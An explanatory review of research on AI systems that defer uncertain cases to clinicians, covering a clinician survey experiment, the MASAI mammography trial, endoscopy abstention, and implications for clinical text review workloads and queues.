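*On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people decide deferred cases as they would without AI. The study included 259 clinicians in nine US states. About a quarter were physician assistants or nurse practitioners, and most of the others were physicians. Each clinician read nine descriptions of real patients admitted with acute respiratory failure, judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were each contributing, and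 then chose treatments.

The first three cases came without AI, and the other six came with predictions from a model that used chest X-rays and structured records such as laboratory results, but no clinical text. The model made 135 predictions, three for each of 45 patients, and was right on 75% of them.

The team picked 28 predictions on which the model was right only about 10% of the time to represent those a very good selection rule would withhold. They did not build a working confidence score. They randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and 134 to see "the model defers to you" in place of those 28. The second group first had to answer a question correctly to show they understood that a deferral was not an opinion either way.

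The results below cover only the 28 conditions with bad predictions. The false positive rate is the share of patients without a condition whom clinicians diagnosed with it or treated for it.

| | No AI | Bad predictions shown | Bad predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| False positive rate, diagnosis | 27% | 43% | 21% |
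| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False positive rate, treatment | 38% | 53% | 40% |

Withholding the bad predictions restored most of the lost diagnostic accuracy, mainly by preventing false positives. But clinicians still missed more diagnoses and treatments than they did without AI. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, a relative increase of 18% that was not statistically significant. Missed treatments rose by a relative 35%, which was significant. Treatment accuracy recovered only 5 of the 11 percentage points it had lost, so the paper's summary, "nearly maintains overall accuracy", describes diagnosis better than treatment.

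Jabbour and colleagues suggest three explanations. Clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the patient did not have the condition, despite passing the comprehension question. They may also have given more weight to the conditions for which they saw predictions, because those came to mind more easily. Or the deferral may have made the case seem harder and led clinicians to think more slowly and analytically, which some research links to diagnostic errors. Clinicians did rate these cases as slightly harder, at 1.27 on a four-point scale compared with 1.17 without AI.

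The first two explanations fit the diagnosis results better because they predict fewer positive answers for the withheld condition. A general increase in errors would not explain why false positives fell below their level without AI. However, the study can't distinguish between the explanations, and the false positive rate for treatment did not fall in the same way.

The study also supports the idea that reviewers do worse on the cases a model should defer. Without AI, clinicians were right on 66% of the 28 conditions the model got wrong and 80% of the other 107. Their error rate was therefore 34% on the conditions the model should have deferred, compared with about 23% across all 135.

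Withholding still gave the highest overall accuracy. Clinicians who saw only the good predictions reached 86% accuracy on those 107 conditions. Weighted by the size of the two sets, overall accuracy was about 81% with withholding, 79% with every prediction shown and 77% without AI. A hospital would have to decide whether that gain was worth more missed treatments.

The survey's participants saw no real patients and spent about 20 minutes in total on the nine cases. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could account for part of the difference. The selection rule was far better than a real confidence score would be. With a real score, clinicians would see some confident wrong predictions and would not see some correct ones. After a few weeks, they might learn what a deferral usually means. Jabbour and colleagues also point out that more training might reduce the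 misses.

### Retrospective tests on medical images

Deferral has a longer history in imaging. In *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis*, a model diagnosed pneumonia on the X-rays where it was confident, just over half of them, and passed the rest to a group of radiologists. The combination was more accurate than the radiologists or the models alone.

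*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar arrangement called decision referral. The system automatically classifies mammograms when its predictions are certain and refers the rest to a radiologist. A second component checks for cancers after the radiologist has read the image.

CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) developed with Google Research, uses a trained policy to decide whether to rely on an existing diagnostic model or defer to clinicians. On a large set of UK mammograms, it reduced clinicians' workload by 66% and produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers, without missing more cancers. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives for three of five commercial models.

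Google DeepMind describes these as hypothetical medical settings. Retrospective tests use answers that clinicians gave in ordinary work, before any program deferred cases to them. The tests therefore assume that deferral doesn't change how clinicians answer, an assumption that failed, at least for treatment, in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment. A trial in which radiologists work with the system avoids that assumption.

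### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to ordinary screening or screening with AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, and the score determined whether one radiologist or two read it.

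The program did not clear or recall anyone. Every examination had at least one human reader, and radiologists made every decision to call a woman back. The first safety analysis, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, gives the results by score for the first 40,000 women in the AI group:

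| Risk score | Women | Readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One, with suspicious areas marked | 30 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two, with suspicious areas marked | 208 |

In MASAI, the program sent the examinations with the highest risk to a second reader, rather than those with the least certain predictions, so the trial did not test abstention.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported on the whole trial in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Only 7.2% of examinations in the AI group had a score of 10. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in that group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group. They found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, with almost the same number of false positives (772 and 765, respectively).

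The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Finding more cancers wouldn't be enough to show that screening had improved, because some of them might never have caused harm. In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's standard for being no worse, which allowed up to 20% more interval cancers, but it did not establish that AI reduced them.

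Sensitivity (recall) was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, so most of the difference in sensitivity comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. Some of those may be overdiagnosed, but this is less of a concern because Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, the type most likely to be harmless.

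The trial tested risk scores, marks on the images and fewer second readings together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also took place in one screening programme, with one piece of software, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists.

Leaving the examinations with the lowest scores unread would have removed about two thirds of the remaining readings among the first 40,000 women and missed 6 of the 244 cancers found. But the radiologists could see the scores, so they may have looked less carefully at low-risk images and overlooked other cancers. According to AJMC (2026), Jessie Gommers, lead author on the final results, said that a radiologist must still read every examination and that the trial does not support replacing staff.

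Another group has since tried leaving low-risk examinations unread, which is closer to the automatic clearing that text systems do. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto) describes the group's prospective study, published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, in which radiologists read only about a third of mammograms. The cancer detection rate rose by 15% and the recall rate by nearly as much. The detection rate doesn't count cancers in the unread examinations, however, so data on interval cancers are again needed to estimate how many were missed.

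### Confident errors in endoscopy

*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* (Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested abstention on images from inside the digestive tract. Five networks were trained on 837 images of one size and tested together on 5,909 images of other sizes, to imitate a change of equipment. ROC-AUC was 0.723, compared with 0.994 when training and test images were a random mix. When the system kept only the quarter of test images with the most confident predictions, accuracy rose from 68.3% to 85.2%.

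The improvement came mostly from normal images. Among the images it kept, the system correctly classified 98.5% of the normal ones but only 61.1% of the abnormal ones. It deferred three quarters of the images, including about four in five abnormal ones, so endoscopists would still have to find most of the disease.

Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues' figures imply that their system confidently labelled about 1,140 images normal, and that about 200 of these (18%) showed disease. This casts doubt on their conclusion that abstention reliably picks out "confident-normal cases". The system's confident abnormal labels were much more accurate, with about 96% correct.

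No endoscopist took part in the study, but the formula can estimate the error rate if one did. Suppose the endoscopist misreads 5% of any set of images. If the endoscopist reads every image, the error rate is 5%. If the classifier handles the quarter of images with the highest confidence scores, the overall error rate is 0.25 × 14.8% + 0.75 × 5% = 7.5%. The endoscopist would read a quarter fewer images, but total errors would rise by half.

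### What carries over to text

The effects of rarity in cancer screening carry over well to detecting crisis messages. Screening in the AI group of MASAI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, and about 5.5 per 1,000 of Cerebral's messages were crises. In both settings, a small group of high-scoring cases contains most of the positives, so reviewers can use the score to focus on them.

The workload saving in MASAI applies less well to clinical text, because it came from using one reader instead of two, and most clinical text has one reader or none. A hospital that automates diagnosis coding usually goes from one coder to no coder, and MASAI provides no evidence that this is safe. The closest text equivalent to MASAI would be a system that sends the riskiest reports to a second registrar and has one registrar read the others.

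Mammography also has an independent way to discover misses, because a missed cancer often shows up later. A few text tasks have a similar check. A registry may learn of a missed cancer from another hospital, and a patient whose message the system cleared may arrive at an emergency department. A missed diagnosis code usually doesn't show up later in this way, so a coding team has to look for misses with random audits.

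Reviewers of clinical text are also less likely than reviewers of images to have all the evidence they need in front of them. A mammogram contains most of what a radiologist uses to decide on recall, whereas a registrar coding a pathology report sometimes needs the rest of the patient's record.

Jabbour and colleagues' findings probably apply most directly to coding software that withholds single codes. A coder would see suggestions for some diagnoses and a blank, or a notice of deferral, for others. If coders take the blank to mean that no code applies, they will miss diagnoses they would have found without the software. An explicit notice did not prevent this in the experiment. Requiring a yes or no for every withheld code might work better, but would take coders more time.

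### Review time and queues

The share of cases deferred is a poor measure of the work left for clinicians. If reading 1,000 notes takes 50 hours, an average of 3 minutes each, and the 200 deferred notes take 6 minutes each because they are harder, review takes 20 hours. The classifier then handles 80% of the notes but saves only 60% of the reading time.

The same caution applies to the 44% reduction in MASAI, which measures readings rather than hours. Lång and colleagues estimated that reading the first 80,000 examinations would take one radiologist 4.6 months less, assuming 50 readings an hour. The trial mostly removed second readings of low-risk images, which may be the quickest kind, so the time saved could be less than they estimated.

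Extra deferrals can also do more harm than good. Moon and colleagues report that South Korean child counsellors each handled 76 cases a month in 2020, compared with 15 in the United States in 2021. If a quarter of sessions were deferred, a South Korean counsellor would have 19 a month to assess. Deferring half would raise that to 38 and, if the counsellors were right 80% of the time, lower overall accuracy.

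For urgent messages, waiting time matters as much as total hours, and it rises steeply as reviewers approach full capacity. In a standard model of a queue with one reviewer, random arrivals and varying review times,

average time to a decision = 1 / (cases the reviewer can handle per hour − cases arriving per hour).

If a reviewer can handle 10 messages an hour and 8 arrive per hour, the average time from a message's arrival to the end of its review is 30 minutes. At 9 arrivals an hour the average is 60 minutes, and at 9.5 it is two hours. Slightly reducing the lower cut-off can therefore catch a few more crises but delay the response to all of them. A daily limit on reviews does not prevent a long queue at the busiest hour.

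Ordering the queue by score greatly shortens the wait for urgent cases. Suppose 9 messages arrive per hour and the one with the highest risk always goes ahead of the others. In the same model, the urgent message gets a decision in about 12 minutes and the others in about 66, instead of 60 minutes for everyone. MASAI similarly flagged the 1% of examinations with the highest risk so that radiologists could read them first. Ordering by score works only if the score ranks the urgent cases near the top.

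### Whether reviewers should see the score

In MASAI, radiologists saw the risk score from the start. Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence the readings because they expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on low-risk images and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. Radiologists saw the marks on suspicious areas only after reading the image once.

Hernström and colleagues report that radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women the program placed in the top 1% of risk, although their instructions were to recall all of them unless the finding was an obvious false positive. Less experienced readers might defer to the score more often. In Jabbour and colleagues' survey, bad predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by 21 percentage points among physician assistants and nurse practitioners and by 6 points among physicians, although the study was too small to test that difference.

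A Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD hid the program's results from radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the program as an independent third reader. Examinations it scored above a set threshold went to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged them. Screening with all three readers did better than screening with the two radiologists alone. Showing radiologists the scores and hiding them both worked, but neither study compared the two approaches, so they don't show which is better.

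*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of doctors working with a language model, identifies anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, as one of the problems with such designs. For text review, a sensible compromise is to order the queue by score, hide the score while the reviewer makes a first decision, and then reveal it if the two disagree. The first decisions also give the team a cleaner measure of the reviewer's own error rate to use in the system error formula.

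Even when the score is hidden, reviewers can know that the model was unsure about every case in their queue. They may then start to treat uncertain cases as negative, as some clinicians in the survey seem to have done. A team can reduce this risk by mixing a random sample of accepted cases into the queue without marking them. The team could also use that sample to audit the accepted cases and to measure the reviewers' error rate on easy cases as well as hard ones.
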